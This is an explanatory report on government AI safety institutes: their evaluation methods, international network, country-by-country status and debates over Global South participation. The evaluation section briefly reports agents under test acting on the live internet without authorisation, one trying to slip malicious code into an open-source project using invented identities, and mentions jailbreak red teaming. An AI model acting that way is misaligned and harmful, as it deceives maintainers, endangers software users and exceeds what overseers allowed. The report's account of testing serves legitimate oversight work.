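# Extending AI safety institutes to more countries: capacity, funding and fair participation

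## What AI safety institutes do and which countries have them

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and advises its government on the risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Three years later, eleven countries and the European Union (EU) have opened an institute or announced one, though many of these bodies go by other names, such as "security institute", "centre" or "office". Most belong to rich countries. Nine countries and the EU also form an international network for this work, and Kenya is its only African member. How other countries should take part is an open question, above all for the Global South, meaning the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. (Some authors prefer "Global Majority".)

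### What makes a body an institute

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical government bodies that focus on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers.

All three institutes are part of a government ministry or one of its agencies. Britain's is in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the American one is in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Japanese one is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry. Araujo and colleagues think government status probably helps an institute get access to models, because a company that refuses a voluntary test may face a compulsory one later. It can also give the institute access to sensitive information from other agencies,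 which a university or charity would rarely see.

"Technical" means that the staff can run tests themselves instead of having to rely on a company's reported results. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. The British one hired Geoffrey Irving, another well-known safety researcher.

AI safety institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and leave AI in hospitals, schools or courts to the ministries that already oversee those fields. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) quotes the British definition, under which a frontier model matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. Models that were at the frontier in 2023 are now far behind it, so institutes have to keep testing new ones.

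An institute without regulatory powers cannot fine a developer or block a release. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) notes that if researchers at Britain's institute find a dangerous capability, they cannot necessarily make the company strengthen its safeguards, postpone the launch or submit the model for more tests. They also need the company's goodwill to see its next model, which gives them a reason to criticise gently. Araujo and colleagues nevertheless see an advantage in having no power to punish, because an institute without it attracts fewer political fights and has less bureaucracy.

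The EU's AI Office does much of the work of an institute and represents the EU among the others, but unlike them it is also a regulator. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, against companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Araujo and colleagues sort the institutes' daily work into research, standards and cooperation, with testing central to all three. The research is mostly practical. The British institute, for example, wrote a testing framework named Inspect and released it for anyone to use. Standards work turns a method that one team has tried into a procedure that others can repeat. The American institute drafted guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, and its Japanese counterpart matched Japan's AI guidelines for business, point by point,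 to NIST's framework for managing AI risks. Cooperation covers agreements with companies and with other governments. In 2024 the American developer Anthropic let the British institute test its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet before public release, and the American institute also received the results.

The early institutes took on different shares of this work. Britain and the United States set out to invent tests. Japan announced that its institute would do no research and development and would use what its partners had developed. Araujo and colleagues expected the EU and Canada to rely on Britain and the United States too. As of October 2024, only Britain had published substantial work on concrete evaluations. So even rich governments could run an institute without building new tests from scratch.

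By then, some critics were already saying that the institute model neglected fairness and bias, while others said it neglected innovation. Araujo and colleagues also record complaints that institutes duplicated the work of existing standards bodies and were too close to the companies whose products they tested.

### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. In its early evaluations, the British institute tested whether models could help with cyber-attacks or provide expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used to do harm. It also tested whether models could act on their own in ways that people would struggle to control, and whether users could "jailbreak" them, meaning use prompts to get around their safeguards. Jailbreaking a model to test it is a form of red teaming, in which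 testers try to make a system fail or misbehave so that they can find its weak points before someone hostile does.

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would let a person with little training break into a power company's computers. Its AI safety institute must first define the question precisely. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the British AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises the French institute's advice on how to do this, which is to settle which decision the result will inform, who will make it, and what finding would change the next step. A quick, cheap test can then show whether there is any sign of the risk before anyone spends money on a long one.

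Next the testers choose the tasks. Often they use a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of scoring. For the power company, this might be a set of practice networks with known flaws, some easy to exploit and some hard. The testers must also decide whether to test the model alone or the whole product, including its tools, filters and user interface. Singapore's institute has written guidance on testing whole systems, because testing the model alone can miss how it behaves in the product people use.

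Evaluators then choose the settings, which are how long the model may reason, which tools it may use and how many attempts it gets. Two teams with different settings can get different scores from the same model. In joint best-practice guidance completed in July 2026, several institutes therefore ask evaluators to pay attention both to how they generate a model's answers and to how they mark them.

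A model may score poorly on a first test because it lacks the skill or because the testers prompted it badly. Evaluators therefore improve the prompts and tools over repeated rounds until the model performs about as well as they can get it to, a process called elicitation. They often also loosen the model's safeguards and give it tools and internet access, since a determined attacker might be able to do the same.

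Testing can go wrong. Wählisch recounts that in July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the British institute was testing them. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source software project and invented identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access, but nobody was actively monitoring it. The institute's own staff spotted the behaviour and made it public. A less experienced institute might not have noticed, which is a reason for caution about claims that any country can take up testing quickly.

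After the runs, testers score the results. Simple rules can check whether the agent reached the target file, but another AI model or a human expert has to judge messier outcomes. Testers also need to check the steps an agent took, not just its final result. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent testing, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Older methods check only whether it made the right booking, so they miss a serious mistake along the way unless someone reads the whole record of its steps. Testers also need good logs because a software fault in the test can be mistaken for a failure of the model.

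The institute's last step is to report its findings. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about a test's purpose and method while withholding anything that could help an attacker, such as successful jailbreaks or sets of questions on biological weapons. In the power company's case, the ministry would receive the full findings and the public a shorter account. The developer would probably see the full findings too, but except in the EU, it would be free to decide how to respond. Wählisch points out that companies can also mention a government test in their own publications without disclosing what the testers found.

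### How the model spread

The idea of an AI safety institute came from the British government. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed governments to think about AI risks, and in April 2023 Britain announced a Foundation Model Taskforce. It renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Mohanty and Bharadwaj write that until then, companies had usually just briefed officials on the risks of their models. At the summit, the companies present agreed to independent testing. The United States announced its institute the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024.

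The next summit took place in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's text of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists eleven signatories: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They praised the new institutes and declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The statement committed them to little, referring to sharing information about models "as appropriate" and to steps that governments "may" take.

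The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) launched in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, with the United States as chair. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024) lists ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but are not on the list, although both are EU states and the AI Office represents the EU. Kenya joined the Network without having signed in Seoul.

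The members chose four areas to work on together: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting results, and "advancing global inclusion and information sharing". Their mission statement says the benefits of AI should reach countries at all stages of development. They had also finished a first joint testing exercise, in which several members used a shared method to test the same model, Llama 3.1 405B from the American company Meta. American, British and Singaporean experts led the exercise. They tested the model's general academic knowledge, tendency to make things up and abilities in several languages, and found that small differences in method could shift the results.

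A year later, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced the new name on 9 December 2025 in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), citing the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. It also announced that Britain would coordinate the Network.

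The two oldest institutes had by then also dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which observers took as a sign that it would not work on subjects such as algorithmic bias. On 3 June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* (2025), its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. These tasks fit awkwardly with CAISI's place in a network whose members want to agree on common methods, though they do not rule out joint technical work.

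The American body changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on 12 October, and NIST's own page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, confirms it. The name follows from a late-September executive order that, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* (2026), directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and for now gives both terms the same legal meaning. The center's published tasks are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Other changes may matter more. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and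 that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### Which countries have one

| Country or bloc | Year | Host body | Legal powers over developers | Network member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None | Yes (coordinator) |
| United States | 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology | None; voluntary agreements | Yes |
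| Japan | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None | Yes |
| European Union | 2024 | European Commission | Enforces the AI Act | Yes |
| Singapore | 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | None | Yes |
| Canada | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None known | Yes |
| South Korea | 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None known | Yes |
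| France | 2025 | Four existing organisations, jointly | None known | Yes |
| India | 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | None known | No |
| Australia | 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None known | Yes |
| Germany | 2026 | Federal Office for Information Security and Federal Network Agency | None | No; intends to join |
| Malaysia | 2026 (in development) | AI Malaysia, under the Ministry of Digital | None known; AI bill in preparation | No |
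| Kenya | No details announced | No details announced | None known | Yes |

Membership in the Network appears to be separate from having an institute. When the Network met in Seoul in July 2026, AISI listed the same ten members that had founded it twenty months earlier. In that time India had announced an institute and Germany had decided to establish one, but neither country was on the list. Australia was a founding member but announced its institute only in November 2025, a year after joining.

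Germany may be the first to test whether the list can grow. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an institute, and the government announced the opening on 31 August. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) describe a "virtual" institution that for now relies on two existing agencies for its capacity. They read Germany's joint statements with Britain and France as a sign that it intends to join the Network. According to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026), the information security office handles attacks and misuse, while the network agency handles unintended errors, such as a medical AI overlooking a tumour on an X-ray. Both agencies are regulators in their own fields, and Pralle and colleagues report that interest groups want the institute kept clearly separate from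 them so that developers will trust it with their models.

Malaysia is at an earlier stage. The government announced its institute in July 2026, and Lowyat.NET's *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO* (2026) lists many tasks for it, including safety assessments, red teaming and training specialists. Four months later, the digital minister told parliament that the government was still developing the institute, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026) reported in January 2026 that Kuala Lumpur will also host the secretariat of a Southeast Asian network on AI safety.

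Kenya is the hardest country to classify. Wählisch counts it among the countries that have established institutes, but it joined the Network without announcing any details of one, and membership alone does not show that it has a working laboratory. China is also hard to classify. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that a Chinese AI Safety Network existed, but they found little government involvement in it and little published information, and they did not count it as an institute.

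Wählisch's September 2026 list includes no country in Latin America or the Gulf, and only Kenya in Africa. Araujo and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a second wave of institutes covering innovation and the benefits of AI as well as safety might appeal more to developing countries. Apart from Singapore, only India and Malaysia in the Global South have since announced their own institutes.

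## The case for a few well-funded institutes that share their results

Most countries have no AI safety institute, and one view is that most do not need one. Instead, a few well-funded institutes would test frontier models for everyone and share their findings, and other governments would spend their money acting on the results. Most of the reasoning for this view comes from three think-tank papers written shortly before the Network's first meeting in November 2024. None of the papers proposes shutting out poorer countries, but all three would admit them on different terms from the countries that do most of the testing.

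### From shared risks to shared results

The argument begins with the claim that a frontier model poses much the same dangers everywhere. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) write in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that no country is immune to autonomous cyber-attacks or to chemical, biological and nuclear threats. France and five other states called the risks of frontier models "inherently global" in the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), a declaration they signed in November. If a model can break into a power company's computers in Manchester, it can probably do the same in Freetown when the company there runs the same software, and both companies could learn of the danger from one good test. The claim is weaker for harms that depend on local languages or services, where a result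 from one country may not hold in another.

Expertise is also scarce. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported that the more established institutes had only 20 to 30 staff each, most of them technical. The institutes compete with AI companies for technical staff. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes these staff as the British institute's most critical asset and notes that the institute pays less than the private sector. If thirty more governments started hiring, many of them would bid for the same few specialists.

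Repeating the same safety test brings diminishing returns. If the British institute tests whether a new model can carry out a long cyber-attack, its report gives other governments most of what they could learn from that test. A second institute that repeats the work provides a valuable check, since small differences in method can shift the results. A tenth repetition costs about as much as the second but adds very little, and it occupies a team that could have been testing something else. Adan and colleagues cautiously conclude that it "might be a wasteful duplication of resources" for every country to create an institute in order to join the Network. CSIS makes the same point in terms of economies of scale, and adds that companies also suffer if ten jurisdictions ask them to prove safety by ten different measures. The Future Society, another think tank, proposes in *Safer together* (2024)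 that institutes recognise one another's evaluations, so that a model tested by one would not have to go through the same test again elsewhere.

This is an argument against repeating tests more than against adding institutes. Ten institutes that each studied a different danger would not duplicate each other's tests, which is why the same authors are interested in specialisation. None of them estimates how many institutes would be enough.

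The last premise is that sensitive findings are safer when few institutes hold them. A thorough test of a model's hacking skills may produce a method for getting the model to hack. Adan and colleagues expect governments to hesitate before sharing such material with rivals, or with partners whose computers are poorly protected. Companies may also be less willing to hand over a model if they know the results will be passed on. Adan and colleagues therefore suggest that methods for testing national security risks should perhaps be shared only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence. Britain and Canada have since moved in this direction. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will send sensitive reports through the channels of Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

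These points suggest that other countries gain most by using shared results, but the last one weakens that conclusion, because the findings that would most help a government protect its power grid are the ones a small circle is most likely to keep to itself. Adan and colleagues list a modest set of things that carry little risk if shared: how a country set up its institute, which models to test and for what, testing software, and a definition of an AI incident. They would also like institutes to exchange some test results, so that those without access to a model still know what it can do. The Paris Call goes a little further. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), its signatories want a public directory of non-sensitive results, though the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. If the directory appears, any country could consult it without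 joining anything.

### Tiers, specialities and a secretariat

Adan and colleagues propose dividing the Network into three tiers, with more access and more obligations at each step. The table applies these tiers to Sierra Leone, a low-income country with no institute. Its leader joined the video meeting that produced the Paris Call, but Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) does not list the country among the signatories.

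| Tier | What Sierra Leone would need | What it would receive | What it would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Relevant expertise, but no safety programme | A place in particular working groups or projects; selected resources; no formal part in decisions | Expert advice; work on those projects; help with public engagement |
| Associate | The beginnings of a government effort on AI safety | A place in working groups; selected shared resources; a seat without a vote when core members decide | Active work in the groups; information for the shared pool |
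| Core | An established, well-resourced institute with strong cybersecurity | A full vote; all shared resources; the chance to lead working groups | Part in all activities; help with running the Network, such as hosting meetings |

Sierra Leone would start as an observer, in the same tier as universities and AI companies. Suppose the British institute then found that a new model could attack power grids. Sierra Leone could use the Network's software and guidance. It might also send an engineer to a project on protecting grids, perhaps with help from the joint fund that Adan and colleagues suggest for members that cannot cover their own costs. But it would have no right to the detailed finding. If it set up a small team in a ministry and became an associate, it could join more of the work and listen while the core members made decisions.

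In practice, some core members would be better informed than others. Adan and colleagues advise against extending pre-release access (a developer's permission to test a model before the public can use it) to the whole Network, and they consider some information from companies too sensitive even for some core members.

Kenya has announced no details of an institute, so under the tiers it would probably become an associate and lose its equal standing. In 2024, CSIS described a network without formal ranks, in which members had equal responsibilities by default and acted by consensus. CSIS does not propose tiers, but it would give members a say in proportion to the money, time and expertise they contribute. It also suggests that newcomers might have to show a minimum level of skill before joining, and that other countries could work with the Network through bodies such as the G20. CSIS expected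 this to put the United States and Britain in charge. It wanted American leadership partly because the resulting practices would mostly affect American companies. Microsoft funded the paper. These facts don't make the proposal wrong, but an official in Freetown would have good reason to consider them.

Specialisation offers smaller members a better-defined role. In 2024 CSIS thought it too early to assign fixed tasks, but it suggested that the American, British and Singaporean institutes do more of the work while countries such as Kenya and Australia contribute in more specialised ways. It did not say what Kenya's speciality might be. In *Safer together*, the Future Society imagines some institutes concentrating on incident response and others on technical tests. Singapore already has something like a speciality in red teaming across languages and cultures, on which its government worked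 with Anthropic. When Singapore, Canada and France published advice on testing in 2026, each took a different topic. Dividing the tests themselves would require much more trust than dividing the writing.

Someone also has to keep the work going between meetings. Adan and colleagues propose a small secretariat with permanent seats for the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and one to three rotating seats for other core members. The Future Society compares three alternatives. A rotating secretariat spreads influence but loses institutional knowledge at each handover. A permanent one in a single country is more stable but may look biased. One inside the United Nations or the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would reach states without institutes but could be slow and pay less attention to frontier risks. With Britain as coordinator, the Network is closest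 to the single-country model.

Adan and colleagues propose two kinds of working group under the secretariat: standing groups for permanent topics and temporary ones for single projects. They think the temporary groups suit newcomers, because cooperation that goes badly would last only as long as the project.

### Britain's "middle powers" plan

On 28 April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, proposed closer work among "middle powers", countries with influence but much less AI capacity than the United States or China. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) mentioned Germany, France, Canada, Japan, Australia and South Korea. She wanted these countries to invest together in parts of the AI industry where they have an advantage, and to combine their efforts on AI security. The British institute had just tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and confirmed that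 it could find new security flaws in software. Kendall told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from that work (Reuters, 2026, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*).

Her only dated promise on testing was that the Network would publish best practice in July, and it did. According to the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guidance covers tests that can be repeated and scored without a person judging each answer. It is meant for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, so countries beyond the Network can use it too.

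Britain has also signed agreements with individual countries, starting with Australia in May. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* commits the two institutes to sharing research findings and could lead to staff exchanges. Britain renewed its partnership with Canada in October. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, issued in November, the British institute and a Norwegian body, AI Norway, would exchange best practice on security and testing. Because Norway is outside the Network, this agreement most resembles what a country without a strong institute might want, although the two ministers committed only to "explore" collaboration.

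Other middle powers have been organising without waiting for Britain. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes a joint call for measures to control frontier models, led by Norway and Finland and signed by 20 countries and the EU, but not by Britain. Prime Minister Andy Burnham took part in the Paris meeting in November and offered the institute's expertise, but Britain was not one of the six states that signed the declaration. Burnham plans to make AI prominent in Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

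So far the plan has mainly strengthened ties among countries that already had money and expertise, such as Australia, Canada and Norway. For Sierra Leone, its most useful product is the published guidance.

### Dependence, withdrawal and neglected risks

A country that relies on a foreign institute also relies on the government behind it. NIST (2026), the American institute's parent agency, said in February that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. An institute that advocates for its own country's interests might choose not to test a product, or be slow to share an awkward finding, and a country with no testers of its own would have no way of knowing.

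Supporters can argue that a group of institutes is harder to influence than one, that published methods let others check the work, and that a new national institute would still depend on the goodwill of foreign developers. These are good arguments for a country with at least a few people who can read an evaluation critically and ask what it left out, but a country without them would have to take the shared results on trust. So even this approach requires some spending on domestic expertise, though far less than a full laboratory would cost.

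Cooperation can also stop suddenly. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them, and a British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that testing would continue but said that anyone reliant on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". When the British institute cannot test a model, every country waiting for its results goes without them too. In *Safer together*, the Future Society had warned that relying too heavily on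 partner institutes could be very damaging if political tensions ended the cooperation.

Supporters of a few strong institutes reply that the interruption was short, and that a small new institute would have had even less power to resist it. Some of what the strong institutes share is also hard to take back. Several national institutes already use Inspect, the British testing software, and could keep using it after a quarrel. Spreading the tests over more countries also gives less protection than it seems to, because most leading developers are American, and the US government could make the same request about the French or Japanese institutes on the same day.

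The core institutes may also ignore risks that matter more in other countries. Britain dropped bias and freedom of speech from its institute's focus when it renamed the institute, according to Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad 'despierta'*. A health chatbot that gives dangerous advice in Krio, Sierra Leone's most widely spoken language, could pass every test for cyber-attacks and biological weapons.

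Adan and colleagues reply that leaving a subject out of the Network does not imply that it is unimportant, since other forums can take it up. They and CSIS also expect a wider membership to notice dangers that the present members have missed, which a temporary working group could then study. Under the tiered design, Sierra Leone could report the chatbot problem and lend people to a project on it, but the core members would decide whether the project went ahead.

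## The case for national institutes built around local risks

The argument for national institutes begins with local risks that foreign institutes cannot be expected to test for. Sierra Leone's health ministry, for example, cannot expect an institute in London to check whether a chatbot gives safe advice in Krio. Even if a few strong institutes are best placed to test frontier models for skill in cyber-attacks or biology, a country may still want its own testers to check the products that its clinics, farmers and government offices use. Supporters add that a country with no testers has to trust foreign companies and governments, and that a local institute can advise the country's own regulators.

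### Self-reliance

In an October 2026 Hindustan Times column, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, Rudra Chaudhuri, a former director of the think tank Carnegie India, expects the leading AI companies to agree on common safety standards and the strongest government institutes to endorse them. India is one of the world's largest AI markets, but it has to take those standards and the models on trust because it cannot test them itself. No Indian body, public or private, exists solely to test models for Indian users. India's armed forces, which are considering AI for everything from payroll to targeting, have the same problem. Chaudhuri argues that the company selling a system that may inform the use of force should not be the only one to vet it.

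Testing would also give a government evidence to use in negotiations. Chaudhuri complains that India has a voice in most of the forums now drafting AI rules, but few measurements of its own to support its positions. In late September the American and Chinese presidents agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits. Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission, responded that India and other countries should help shape any rules, as Ayush (2026) reported in *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*.

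Podar, Baffour and colleagues make a similar case for poorer countries in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, written for the youth organisation Encode Justice ahead of the Paris AI summit of February 2025. They argue that without institutes, the Global South will passively receive standards that do not fit its economies, and companies may take their riskiest products to the countries with the weakest rules. They cite as a precedent the toxic waste that rich countries shipped to poor ones in the 1980s and 1990s, until a treaty restricted the trade.

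Podar and colleagues want a feasibility study within six months, funding proposals within a year and the first groundwork after two years. Institutes in rich countries would write "localised adaptation blueprints", which are versions of their own safety procedures adapted with partners in a poorer country to its languages, regulations and infrastructure. They would also host fellows from the new institutes and agree in advance how to help in an AI emergency. Because all these recommendations are for rich governments, the new institutes would at first rely heavily on the countries whose influence they are supposed to balance, though donors cannot easily take back training once they have provided it.

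A national institute would not end a country's dependence on foreign AI. Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026) describes India as still relying heavily on foreign models, processors and cloud services. Indian testers could tell their government what was wrong with an imported model, but the government might have no comparable replacement.

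### Harms that outsiders miss

Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records some of the best examples of local harm, from a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation, who comes from Malawi, imagined a service there that advises pregnant women. A woman whose waters have broken needs to get to a clinic, but the local phrase for this translates literally into English as having thrown away water, and a model that reads it that way will miss the emergency.

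A local institute could look for such failures without a large computer or special access to the model. The work mainly requires people who know the language and the health service. Staff might ask midwives in several districts how women describe the main danger signs, send those messages to the chatbot many times, and have nurses judge whether each answer would have got the woman to a clinic. If too many answers failed, the institute would tell the health ministry, which could require a fix before renewing the contract.

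A product can also do harm even when its words are correct. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, described a farming service that speaks to women in a male voice. Where violence against women is common and nobody has consulted them about the design, the voice can make matters worse. Chair said something like this had already happened when a community got new internet services.

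Local knowledge also covers how to respond to risks. Podar and colleagues cite M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile money service, which lifted about 194,000 households out of poverty but also exposed people to new kinds of fraud. Officials in the region have had to develop responses that regulators elsewhere may never have needed.

These examples make a good case for local testers. They are less helpful on whether the testers should work for the state.

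### Testing without a state institute

Sibande and Chair were speaking at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of research and civil-society organisations that is separate from the governments' Network. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab in India, the responsible AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center for AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, said at the launch that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own institutes soon. Aneja thinks independent groups can fill part of the gap because they work close to where people use AI.

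The group announced five projects for its first year. It would build benchmarks in several languages, classify gender-related harms so that people can report them consistently, and write guidance for governments that buy AI. It would also develop better ways to evaluate AI, starting with its effects on jobs, and check whether AI health information tools help doctors. The buying guidance may matter most, since a government that cannot regulate a foreign developer can still refuse to buy from it.

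An independent group can criticise a project the ministry favours more freely than the ministry's own staff, but it has less claim on confidential information and often less money. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said that researchers in these countries lack computing power and red-teaming skills and mostly have to test models from outside. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft pointed out that one evaluation before release is not enough, because a product's behaviour can change, and that testing has to cover thousands of languages. Repeating tests every year is difficult on project grants, which is probably the best reason for a government to pay for a permanent team.

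### India's hub and spokes

Indian opinion was divided before the government announced an institute. Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, described supporters who hoped an institute would supply testing skills the government lacked and encourage other developing countries to set up their own. Sceptics in industry and government expected another bureaucracy in a field that already involved many ministries. Some suspected that India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to.

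Chaudhuri suggested leaving regulation to the ministries and creating something closer to a shared laboratory, perhaps at a leading technical university. People from Kenya, Nauru or Germany could go there to work on AI for farming, water or health, with cheap computing power and open models to adapt using local data. The plan was as much about developing AI as checking it. In a column two years later, Chaudhuri put far more weight on testing.

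India's electronics and information technology ministry announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, as part of the IndiaAI Mission. In its "hub and spoke" design, a small central office sets priorities and forms partnerships, while universities, companies and civil-society groups do much of the technical work. This lets India use outside experts without hiring them as civil servants. But separate projects tend to produce separate tools, so the design still needs a hub capable of combining them into tests, maintaining them and running them on new models.

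By October 2026 the Mission had chosen 13 safety projects in two rounds. News On AIR (2024) reported the first eight, whose themes included reducing bias, protecting privacy, auditing algorithms and "machine unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. The second round drew more than 400 proposals, according to Rediff's *IndiaAI*. Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) lists the five winners. Three are forensic tools, including one from IIT Kharagpur that detects fake voices. Another addresses gender bias in farming AI, and the last is building security tests for generative AI.

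The Mission had chosen the first eight projects and invited proposals for the rest before the ministry announced the institute. The projects are therefore better evidence of what an Indian grant programme can do than of the institute's own work.

The institute was still taking shape in late 2026. In May the Mission advertised for a director in IndiaAI's job notice *Director* (2026). The duties included settling the institute's scope of work and getting the hub-and-spoke model running. In September, IndiaAI's *General Manager* (2026) advertised another post to "support the establishment" of the institute and help design it. Shrivastava said in October that more projects would follow the institute's "formal constitution". The Mission has also lost its chief executive. Since June the head of the national identity authority has run it as an additional duty, according to Indian Mandarins' *UIDAI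 CEO gets additional charge of CEO AI Mission* (2026).

At the same October event, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said that India had not yet produced a single AI safety benchmark. So after nearly two years, India had funded useful safety research but had no working national laboratory.

India had more success as a host. In February 2026 it held the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Eighty-seven countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026), which recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of safety tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone can adapt. The summit's partners, including the British institute, asked developers to submit open-source tools by the end of March. Leading AI companies also promised to share data on how people use their models and to work on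 benchmarks in more languages.

The Commons could save a country like Malawi months of writing software. The country's staff would still have to choose a suitable tool, add the phrases that Malawian women use and interpret the results. The Commons is voluntary and non-binding, and the declaration set aside no money for it.

### Malaysia's national company

In July 2026 Malaysia's government launched a limited company, AI Malaysia Berhad, and announced a Malaysian AI Safety Institute under it. The company replaced the National AI Office, which opened in December 2024 and mainly developed policy. AI Malaysia also coordinates how ministries carry out that policy, tracks their progress, develops standards and ethical guidelines, and manages international partnerships.

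Accounts of the launch differ on which body is the institute. One describes AI Malaysia as taking on the role of "national AI Security Institute", while another describes the Malaysian AI Safety Institute as a separate body with its own tasks. Most likely, AI Malaysia holds the official role and is responsible for the institute, which will be its technical arm. This is consistent with the digital minister's statement to parliament in November, four months after AI Malaysia opened, that the institute was still in development.

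| Part of the plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Malaysia | Running since July |
| National AI Action Plan 2026–2030 | Launched, with 28 initiatives: half for particular sectors, half for skills, computing, governance and other foundations |
| Malaysian AI Safety Institute | Announced but still in development |
| AI Governance Bill | In preparation; the government aimed to finish it by the end of the year |

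A foreign institute that wants a Malaysian partner can therefore contact AI Malaysia now, but it may have to wait for a Malaysian testing team. Once that team exists, Malaysia's design has an advantage over India's, because the same organisation would oversee the tests and coordinate the ministries that need the results, and the bill could give those results a legal use.

### How much "safety" should cover

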